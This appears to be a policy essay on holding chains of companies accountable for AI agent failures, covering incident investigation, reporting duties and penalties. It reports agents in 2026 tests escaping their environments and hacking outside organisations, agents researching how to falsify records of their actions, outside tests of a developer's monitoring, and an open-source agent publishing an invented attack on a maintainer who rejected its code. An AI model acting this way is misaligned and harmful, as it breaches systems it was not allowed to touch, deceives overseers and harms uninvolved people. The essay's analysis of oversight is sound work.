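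In September 2014 the federal judge Carl Barbier assigned 67 per cent of the fault for the same disaster to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton, and found BP grossly negligent. He had heard witnesses under oath, whereas the commission never obtained the power to compel testimony. That power matters when a company has something to hide. In 2013 Halliburton pleaded guilty to destroying the results of computer simulations it had run after the blowout. But the ruling came more than four years after the blowout, and it did not set out how the government should organise the regulation of drilling, as the commission had already done. Neither the commission nor the court held individuals to account to any great extent. Prosecutors charged two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges, and nobody went to prison.

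Thompson's third case concerns the agencies that rated mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis. The banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that gave honest low ratings risked losing clients. Rating these securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. Some analysts at the agencies knew that highly rated securities were almost worthless. Congress's inquiry into the crisis split along party lines. The majority listed so many culprits that the minority objected, "When everything is important, nothing is." The minority's own list consisted mainly of impersonal forces.

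The Senate adopted a plan, which the final law dropped, for an independent board to assign a credit rating agency to each new security based on the agency's record. The banks would still have paid for the ratings, but they could no longer have shopped around. The board would not have repeated the agencies' work, so the Securities and Exchange Commission could have supervised it fairly easily. A public body that checked the ratings themselves would have needed another body to check its work, and so on without end. Developers of AI models now choose the companies that test their models, much as the banks chose their raters.

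### The Post Office and Fujitsu

Britain's Post Office scandal, unlike any of Thompson's cases, involved software that a supplier ran and another organisation relied on. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built and maintained by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of these branches, and their contracts made them repay shortfalls. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences based on its figures. The Post Office itself was the prosecutor in about 700 of these cases.

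Each party had part of the information. Fujitsu's engineers knew about faults in the software and could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. The Post Office knew how many sub-postmasters were reporting unexplained losses. Each sub-postmaster knew only that her own figures were wrong, and many recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. The 2,000 refund customers are in a similar position to the sub-postmasters.

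Several forums could have put the parts together much earlier.

| Forum | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Post Office investigators | From 1999 | They investigated, and the Post Office then prosecuted and recovered the money itself |
| Criminal courts | About 15 years | They presumed that computers worked properly, and defendants lacked the data to show otherwise |
| Ministers | From 1999 | The government owned the Post Office but treated complaints as a matter for its managers |
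| Second Sight, outside accountants | 2012–2015 | They found faults, but the Post Office had hired them, disputed their findings and ended their work |
| Criminal Cases Review Commission | 2015–2020 | It took five years to send the first large group of cases to appeal |
| High Court | 2017–2019 | It found that Horizon's errors could cause shortfalls, in a case brought by 555 people |

The criminal courts had the independence that Thompson asks for, but they lacked the knowledge that Second Sight was acquiring. Second Sight, however, depended on the Post Office, which it was examining. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office stopped using the engineer as a witness but did not tell the people already convicted.

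The High Court finally obtained enough of Fujitsu's records to judge the system. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it, so the claimants received about £20,000 each. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, some of them nearly two decades old.

The government had set up an inquiry in 2020 without legal powers. In June 2021 it made the inquiry statutory, which allowed the chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, to compel witnesses and documents. Executives, lawyers, investigators and Fujitsu's engineers then had to answer questions in public about what each had known and when. Fujitsu's European head admitted that the company had known of faults early on. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and recommended changes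 to the compensation schemes.

The inquiry deserves only part of the credit. Parliament cleared hundreds of the remaining victims by statute in May 2024, a few months after a television drama about the case caused a public outcry. A statutory inquiry also cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. But this one did show how much depends on the power to compel evidence. Journalists had reported the sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009, but it took more than a decade for any forum to question the supplier and the deployer together.

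An overseer could have shortened this considerably. Someone with access to both Fujitsu's fault records and the Post Office's list of disputed shortfalls might have seen within months that some of the faults matched shortfalls on the list.

### Learning separately from blame

Aviation has such investigators. Under the international rules, their only objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. They should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) brings in staff from the airline, the manufacturer and other companies with relevant expertise, but keeps out their lawyers and insurers. It can't fine anyone, and its conclusions about the cause are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. An engineer can therefore explain a mistake to the investigators without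 their conclusions being used against the engineer's company in such a lawsuit.

Investigations after an incident work well for chains of companies. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors. Boeing had designed a flight-control system that relied on a single sensor, a repair shop in Florida had probably set the sensor wrongly, the airline had not dealt properly with faults on earlier flights, and the crew had struggled to handle the emergency. No single company could have given this account. The investigators finished within a year, but that was too slow to prevent a second 737 MAX crash, which killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019.

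An air-accident report identifies who did what, down to which crew member moved which control, but sets no penalty. The objection to inquiries of this kind is that they let people escape judgement, and Thompson's criticism of the 9/11 report seems to support it. But the 9/11 commission also left out much of the description of who did what, and this second omission made its report so hard to use.

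Keeping blame out of an investigation is therefore defensible as long as another forum can assign it. On the day the Lion Air report appeared, the American aviation regulator revoked the repair shop's certificate. Prosecutors pursued Boeing, although a jury acquitted the only employee they charged. Regulators can also take away a pilot's licence or an airline's permission to fly. Most companies that build AI agents face nothing comparable, so a no-fault inquiry might be the only response to one of their failures.

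In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. An AI regulator could offer similar protection to engineers who report a near miss, such as a date check that failed in testing.

### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at three large developers entered the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests. The developers were measuring how well their models could hack and had reduced the usual safeguards to do so. The incidents were the first serious test of how to investigate agents, and companies ran most of the investigations themselves.

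| Developer | How the incident became public | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible | OpenAI with outside advisers; two research groups examined part of it |
| Anthropic | It searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed three incidents on 30 July | Anthropic and its test partner, Irregular |
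| Meta | It confirmed an incident in early August | Meta, which promised a report |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a good example of the defect Thompson describes. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using forbidden internet access and exchanging messages with other agents. When OpenAI responded to a related security problem on 5 July, the people leading the response had the power to stop the tests but did not know how significant the earlier signs were, and the tests resumed. An overseer whose job was to collect such observations from every team might have connected them.

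The other incidents involved a supplier, Irregular, which ran test environments for both Anthropic and Meta. A wrong setting left some of these environments connected to the internet. Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no model had escaped from a closed environment. A fault at one supplier thus affected at least two customers, much as a fault in one model could affect 500 retailers.

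Anthropic responded differently from Meta. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company said that both it and its partner could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully. It said that, following a "blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to get repairs made, and more informative than blaming a supplier. But it also resembles the ritual acceptance of full responsibility that Thompson distrusts, because Anthropic named two companies but did not say which roles in either should have made the checks.

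The affected organisations depended heavily on the developers' honesty. Neither of the two that Anthropic first reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and had to search about 481 million transcripts in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Without that search, the affected organisation might never have learned of the incident.

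### What outsiders could find out

The closest thing to an independent inquiry came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company had first offered two days, then invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. The researchers read about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

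OpenAI set the scope of the researchers' investigation, which excluded the company's own investigation, its planned remedies and earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers stated that they had noted any omission important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

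Investigators who work by invitation have to consider whether they will be invited again. The outside investigators acknowledged that developers might stop inviting outsiders if they were too harsh, and that this concern affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The rating agencies had a cruder version of the same problem.

Under this arrangement, the researchers learned a lot about the agents but very little about the people involved. They could explain how the agents had cooperated, but their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped the tests in May. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

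Senators asked some of the missing questions. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta who could authorise tests with reduced safeguards, when it had told the affected organisation and whether it had informed any federal agency. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of all similar incidents, and whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. A good inquiry would ask these questions, but a single senator cannot compel an answer. A Senate subcommittee has more power. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Senator Josh Hawley planned to open an investigation through one, and had sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October.

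Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the incident and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, left test environments or faked results.

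The European Commission has stronger powers. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office also wanted to know whether the agents had entered any organisation based in the EU, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

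The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer, so it meets Lindberg's condition for a forum. It may still lack jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents were being tested when they did the damage. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such work. It would be odd if the Act did not, since the agents entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the research.

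Official bodies can also end up investigating themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, discovered that agents in its own tests had engaged in potentially harmful activity aimed at real people and organisations. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, reports that the institute contained the problem within about an hour of finding it and began an investigation. Although the institute was prompt and open about the incident, it was investigating its own tests. The NTSB avoids this position because it doesn't operate aircraft. A future investigator of AI incidents would be better placed to judge them if it left the risky testing to others.

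### Duties to report an incident

An inquiry can start only when somebody knows there is something to investigate. Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
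| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's developer | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, once those rules apply | The system's provider | 15 days at most, 10 after a death and 2 for the gravest disruptions |

Illinois's law, which is similar to California's and New York's, also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers. If the developers choose their own auditors, the state will recreate the relationship between the banks and the rating agencies, and the Senate's abandoned board would be worth reviving.

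California's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The January incident at Anthropic was not discovered until August. Under a 15-day rule, a company could take seven months to notice an intrusion, report it two weeks later and still be on time. The rule doesn't require companies to look for incidents, so it needs a matching duty to monitor.

How a law defines an incident matters as much as its deadlines. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the loss-of-control rule wouldn't apply. The deception rule might, because METR found agents researching how to falsify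 the records of their own actions, but the company would have many grounds to dispute whether it applies.

European rules are broader in one respect, because signatories to the voluntary code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. When the press revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May, a spokesperson said OpenAI had sent the European Commission an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

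These duties fall mainly on companies that train advanced models or sell high-risk systems. A company such as Irregular, which does neither, does not have to report a wrong setting in a test environment. Agent builders and tool providers mostly have no duty to report either. In the EU, the deployer of a high-risk system must alert the provider and the authorities to a serious incident, but an ordinary retailer's refund agent is unlikely to qualify as high-risk. California also lets members of the public report incidents, but this helps only those who know that an AI system was involved. These laws probably would not have required any of the four companies behind the 2,000 refused refunds to report them.

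*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators, such as logs of the agent's activity, system documentation and information about its tools. Covering deployers is important because they often see the harm first. A reporting system that accepted short notices from all four roles could match a retailer's complaint about wrong dates with a tool provider's notice of a new format, even if neither company thought its own report important.

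### An overseer for a whole chain

Thompson's overseers belong to an organisation or have authority over it. Nobody has authority over the whole chain behind the refund agent, so the companies would have to create an overseer by contract. The overseer would receive every supplier's notice of changes, see samples of the agent's decisions, compare complaints and be able to pause the agent. An overseer with those powers could have caught the blank dates within a day or two.

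One retailer's expected loss of £12,000 a year does not justify paying an overseer £60,000 a year. If the builder supplied similar agents to 20 retailers and employed one overseer for all of them, the combined expected loss would be £240,000 a year, and preventing a quarter of it would cover the overseer's salary.

But the builder would be paying her to report its own missing date check. The Minerals Management Service was in a similar position, because it had to both promote and restrain drilling. The 20 retailers could instead choose her jointly while the builder paid, following the model of the board for credit ratings. They would also need to give her a fixed term, so that neither they nor the builder could remove her for an unwelcome finding.

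Some developers already let outsiders do part of this work. In October 2026 METR described how one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Regular access lets outsiders learn things they could not learn in a six-day visit, but it does not give them the right to return if the company stops inviting them, or the power to make it fix what they found.

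## Consequences that reach the right party

An overseer who finds that the agent builder never wrote a date check can ask for one, but the builder may prefer to keep the £2,000. Whether the builder then adds the date check depends on what it would lose by refusing.

### Penalties for silence

Bovens requires possible consequences for conduct, whereas Lindberg requires only a penalty for failing to inform or explain. In a chain of companies, a forum may need years to find out what each company did before it can penalize conduct, but it can penalize a company for withholding records in the meantime.

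Euro Car Parks was the first company the CMA fined under its new power to impose this kind of penalty. In July 2025 the CMA sent the company a notice demanding information. The CMA says it tried seven times to get a reply, including by registered post, by hand and in emails to directors, and heard nothing for three months. The company began to answer only when the CMA proposed a fine. It said it had blocked the emails because it thought they were a scam. The CMA fined it £473,000 in December, although it had no case open against the company and told the public not to assume that the company had broken consumer law. Euro Car Parks appealed. The CMA has since opened an investigation into the company (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*).

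The same power would be useful in the refund example. The CMA can send an information notice to anyone who may hold relevant material, so it could write to the tool provider, the builder and the model developer as well as the retailer. If the developer ignored a request for test results, the CMA could fine it without first showing that the model was faulty, although collecting the fine from a company abroad might be difficult.

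Enforcement can be slow, however. Five months passed between the notice to Euro Car Parks and the fine. Some companies delete their records much sooner than that, so a forum also needs the power to make them keep those records.

A company can also pay less for withholding information than for the violation it would reveal. If a large company fails to answer, the CMA can fine it up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover, plus up to 5 per cent of its daily turnover for each day of delay. The maximum fine for breaking consumer law is 10 per cent of annual turnover, so a company that feared that fine could refuse to answer for more than 21 months before the penalties for refusing reached the same amount. Developers of general-purpose models have less to gain from refusing under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover,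 for refusing a request for documents as for breaking the Act's other rules.

### Ceilings and actual fines

Where the table gives both a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, the higher one is the limit.

| Law | Who pays | Ceiling for a breach | Ceiling for withholding or misstating information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | 3% or €15 million | The same |
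| EU AI Act, other duties | Providers, deployers and others | 7% or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | 1% or €7.5 million for misleading an authority |
| UK consumer law | Businesses that deal with consumers; anyone who ignores an information notice | 10% or £300,000 | 1% or £30,000, plus a daily penalty |
| UK competition law | Companies that join cartels or abuse a dominant position | 10% | 1%, plus a daily penalty |
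| California, SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | $1 million per violation | The same |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same |

The American maximum fines are low for the size of the companies they apply to. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million. For small companies, though, most of the AI Act's penalties are capped at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, instead of the higher. A builder with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000 for most breaches.

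Some of the EU's maximum fines are still theoretical. The duties on high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not led to a fine by early December.

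The CMA has moved faster. Between April and October 2026 it settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered businesses to repay customers more than £2.3 million. These cases concerned online pricing, so they are only an indirect guide to how the CMA would treat a faulty agent.

The first of them shows how much discretion the CMA has. Two driving schools owned by the AA, a motoring company, had left a compulsory £3 booking fee out of their advertised prices. According to Macfarlanes' *The price isn't right*, the CMA started from 15 per cent of the parent company's UK turnover, or £217.5 million, and took off 5 per cent for cooperation, leaving £206.6 million. It judged this disproportionate, partly because driving lessons were a small part of the AA's business and customers would get their fees back, and cut the figure to £7 million. A 40 per cent discount for admitting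 the breach and settling reduced the fine to £4.2 million.

The third step reduced the fine by about 97 per cent, so nobody can predict a fine from the formula alone. If the retailer in the refund example had a turnover of £50 million, its fine would be about £145,000 at the AA's share of turnover, or about £660,000 at the AA's multiple of customers' losses.

### Whom each instrument reaches

Fines are only one of the consequences a forum can bring about, and they may reach the wrong company.

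| Instrument | Whom it reaches most easily | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A company with money and a clear legal duty | The cost of neglecting the duty |
| Order to repay customers | The company that took or kept their money | Customers' losses |
| Order to modify or stop a system | Whoever controls the system | The system itself |
| Loss of market access | Model developers and other suppliers | Whether anyone can buy the product |
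| Exclusion from public contracts | Companies that sell to government | Future income |
| Compulsory insurance | Whoever the law requires to hold a policy | Whether victims get paid, and the price of taking risks |
| Publicity | Companies whose customers can go elsewhere | Reputation |

The CMA's fines go to the Treasury, so its power to order repayment matters more to customers. The AA had to refund more than 80,000 learner drivers an average of about £9 each. The CMA said they did not have to apply, because the AA would return the money to the cards they had paid with. A similar order would give each of the 2,000 refund customers £60, including those who never complained. Repayments can also cost a company more than a fine. Travers Smith's *B2C businesses* notes that over six years the energy regulator imposed £30 million in fines for breaches of consumer protection rules, and £460 million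 in compensation.

A fine or refund doesn't repair the agent, and Kun treats updating the AI system as a separate step after the sanction. Bovens also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence. A regulator's order can act on the system directly. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because its system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy proceedings at the time, so a large fine would probably have hurt its creditors more than its managers.

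Taking a model off the market is a more drastic step. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them. If the Commission withdrew a model because it invented order dates, 500 retailers, including those that had kept human review, would have to replace it or stop using their agents. A regulator would hesitate to do this, and the developer would know it, so an order to correct the fault by a certain date is more credible.

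Exclusion from public contracts can affect companies further down the supply chain. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, ministers can put a supplier on a debarment list for up to five years, and public bodies must also consider the subcontractors a bidder plans to use. A council buying an AI agent for benefits could therefore insist that the bidder use a different builder. Exclusion has little effect on a tool provider that sells only to shops.

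Companies worry about publicity more than the size of some fines would suggest. In *Euro Car Parks Limited v Competition & Markets Authority* (2026), Euro Car Parks asked the High Court for an injunction to stop the CMA from naming it, and the court refused. The law firm Sprintlaw concludes that a company would need specific evidence of exceptional harm to win such an injunction, and that general fears for its reputation are unlikely to be enough. In the refund example, shoppers would not recognise the tool provider's name, but its business customers would, and they could move to another supplier.

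### How large a penalty has to be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking as a calculation. Someone who weighs only money compares the gain from breaking a rule with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished.

Suppose that human review of small claims would cost the retailer £50,000 a year and prevent one failure a year, and that a forum penalises one failure in ten. Without the reviewers, the retailer would face one extra penalty every ten years on average, so keeping them would be cheaper only if the penalty exceeded £500,000. Of the two estimates based on the AA's fine, £145,000 and £660,000, only the second would be high enough. For a retailer with a turnover below £5 million, even the CMA's maximum penalty would be too low.

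The £500,000 figure doesn't include the refunds. The retailer also keeps £120,000 a year by refusing refunds it owes, which brings its total gain to £170,000 a year. If it has to repay the £120,000 only when a forum catches it, the additional penalty must exceed £1.58 million. Chargebacks and lost customers would lower this figure, since they cost the retailer money whether or not a forum acts.

The next table starts again from the simpler sum and changes one assumption at a time.

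| Change | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | More than £500,000 |
| The forum penalises one failure in two | More than £100,000 |
| The builder has agreed to repay half of any penalty | More than £1 million |
| Insurance pays 80 per cent of any penalty, and the premium ignores precautions | More than £2.5 million |
| The retailer has only £200,000 to lose | No penalty is high enough |

A very large penalty may be unnecessary if failures are more likely to be caught. Travers Smith reports that the CMA already uses AI to look for possible breaches across many businesses. A forum could similarly improve its chance of catching failures by comparing complaints about refunds.

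Cheap precautions also need much smaller penalties. Checking one refusal in fifty might cost the retailer £1,000 a year, so if the sample would reveal the fault in time, a penalty of just over £10,000 would make it worthwhile. The builder's £2,000 date check needs a penalty of just over £20,000. Threatening the retailer with £500,000 would be wasteful if a forum could get the same result by threatening the builder with £25,000, but UK consumer law gives the CMA no obvious way to fine a builder for leaving out a check.

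A contract can sometimes shift the penalty to the right party instead. If the builder has agreed to repay half of a £500,000 penalty, its expected loss is £25,000 a year, which gives it a strong reason to add the check. The clause shifts some of the incentive to take precautions from the retailer to the builder, whose precaution is cheaper. Caps on suppliers' liability usually have the opposite effect. English courts may also refuse to let a company pass on a penalty for its own wrongdoing. In 2010, the Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket chain Safeway from recovering a competition penalty from former directors and employees.

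### Insolvency and insurance

In the example, a company with £200,000 to lose faces an average loss of £20,000 a year, however large the nominal penalty. Review costs £50,000, so skipping it saves the company money on average. A small builder has the same incentive, because it could close and leave the retailer with a claim against a company that has no assets.

Compulsory insurance can help because the company pays before anything goes wrong. An insurer that expected to pay out £500,000 one year in ten would have to charge about £50,000 a year for that risk. If it charged this only to retailers without human review, removing the reviewers would no longer save anything. A flat premium would have the opposite effect, since careful retailers would pay for careless ones.

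Insurance is better suited to compensation than to fines. The FCA, for example, forbids the firms it regulates to insure themselves against its penalties. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 offers a model for paying victims. If a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Under a similar rule for refund agents, customers would get their money without having to prove whose mistake it was. An insurer that covered many of the 500 retailers would also have a strong financial reason to trace their invented dates to one model and pursue its developer.

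Insurers may not want to cover AI agents, because they have little experience on which to base prices and one faulty model could produce hundreds of claims at once. Since January 2026, standard wording for American business policies has included optional exclusions for generative AI. If a law required insurance that insurers refused to sell, it would in effect ban the agents it covered.

### Whether expecting to answer improves judgement

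Becker's reasoning assumes that the retailer decides by calculation, but people at the retailer decide whether to keep the reviewers. Psychologists have tested whether people decide better when they expect to explain themselves. In a typical experiment, researchers tell only some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to someone, then compare the two groups' results.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability did not generally improve people's thinking. People were most likely to think harder and more self-critically if they learned before forming an opinion that they would have to answer for it. It also helped if they did not know the audience's views, and if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, cared about how they had reached their decision and had a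 legitimate reason to ask. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to shift towards it, and those who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done.

A manager who first hears from the CMA in September is therefore likely to justify removing human review in the spring. She might have thought more carefully if the retailer had told her beforehand that an outside expert would question her about it.

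It also matters whether people have to answer for how they decided or for what happened. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, studied people who had put money into a failing product. Judging them on their decision process instead of the outcome made them less inclined to keep investing. Having to answer for a bad result can encourage people to keep trying to rescue the product.

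A much longer experiment, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), complicated this conclusion. It randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which improved other people's forecasts. Answering for both gave some of the advantages of each.

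Forecasters in a tournament repeatedly find out whether they were right. The retailer's manager may see one serious failure in ten years, and whether it happens while she is in charge depends partly on when a supplier changes a date format. Judging her on the steps she took, as the Senior Managers Regime does, is fairer and probably more useful than judging her on results. The retailer could use results to judge the people who check individual refunds, because it can regularly compare their decisions with the original order records.

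Accountability may also make people less willing to trust a machine blindly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. But unlike the reviewer with 72 seconds per claim, they had other instruments to consult.

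Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reviewed five decades of experiments and found, as Lerner and Tetlock had twenty years earlier, that the effects of accountability depend on its form. Much of the evidence comes from laboratories, often with students. Hall (2015), reviewing research since 1998, also describes empirical limitations that have held the field back. None of these experiments put a company at risk of a £500,000 fine, so they are a better guide to how a forum should question a manager than to how much it should fine her employer.

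### Penalties that encourage concealment

A large penalty also gives a company a reason to hide its failures. Bovens and colleagues quote the criminologist John Braithwaite's warning that "big sticks rebound". They mention defensive routines as one of the flaws that can ruin an exchange between actor and forum.

Suppose the retailer discovers the blank dates before anyone else does and faces a £500,000 penalty. If it reports them, it pays £500,000. If it says nothing, it has a one in ten chance of paying, which costs £50,000 on average. Reporting therefore costs £450,000 more on average than staying silent, and doubling the penalty would double that difference.

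One response is to discount the penalty for early disclosure, but the discount has to be very large. In this example, reporting would be cheaper for the retailer only if the discount exceeded 90 per cent. Travers Smith found that the first three businesses the CMA fined for breaking consumer law all received the full 40 per cent discount for settling early. That gives a business good reason to cooperate once an investigation has begun and a penalty is likely, but little reason to report itself beforehand.

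UK competition law goes much further, and the first member of a cartel to report it to the CMA can escape the fine entirely, while later ones get smaller reductions or none. This makes silence riskier for every member, because another may report first. A similar rule could work in a chain of AI companies, because any one company's records may expose the others. The retailer would still have to pay its customers their refunds, and would lose the immunity if it had delayed the report while refusals continued.

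Penalties can also start small. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and warnings and become harsher only if a company does not respond. Magna Carta, Kun's example of accountability, followed the same order, since four barons had to ask the king for redress before all twenty-five could use force. In November 2025, the CMA wrote to more than 100 businesses about their pricing. According to Travers Smith, the CMA's later investigations into hidden fees involved companies that had received such letters, and ignoring one may lead to a higher fine.

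Warnings work less well for a fast agent, which could refuse all 2,000 refunds before the first warning arrived. A regulator could therefore excuse a first mistake only if the company had kept a trace, watched for unusual patterns and stopped the agent promptly.

Neither approach gives the tool provider, the builder or the developer much reason to volunteer what it knows. Immunity helps only a company that fears a fine, and in the refund example that is mainly the retailer, under consumer law. The other three would gain more from reporting early if their contracts made them pay a share of the losses and reduced that share for whichever company reported first.

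## Agents for which no one can be reached

Fines, contracts and immunity only work if there is a company to fine, bind or excuse. The retailer in the refund example is easy to find, but some agents have no company behind them. OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). Anyone can download it, connect it to a model and give it accounts on other people's websites. If it harms a stranger, the stranger may not know whom to complain about. This is the strongest objection to building forums, because a forum needs somebody to question, whatever its powers.

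### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to speed up matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected it. According to his first blog post about the case, which Longterm Wiki has copied, matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. He had also written up this task to give beginners practice.

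The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. It had searched his past work and looked for personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in its reply to the rejection (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post instead of his.

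The account's public records show that it was active continuously for 59 hours and that the attack came eight hours after the start. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the software was running by itself, although the records do not show who gave it the idea for the attack. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that nobody could rule out a human pretending to be an AI.

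The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, by Shambaugh's count. This person had set up and ran the agent, and so was both its builder and its deployer. The operator called the project a social experiment and described sending the agent very short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. They had also switched between models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent did.

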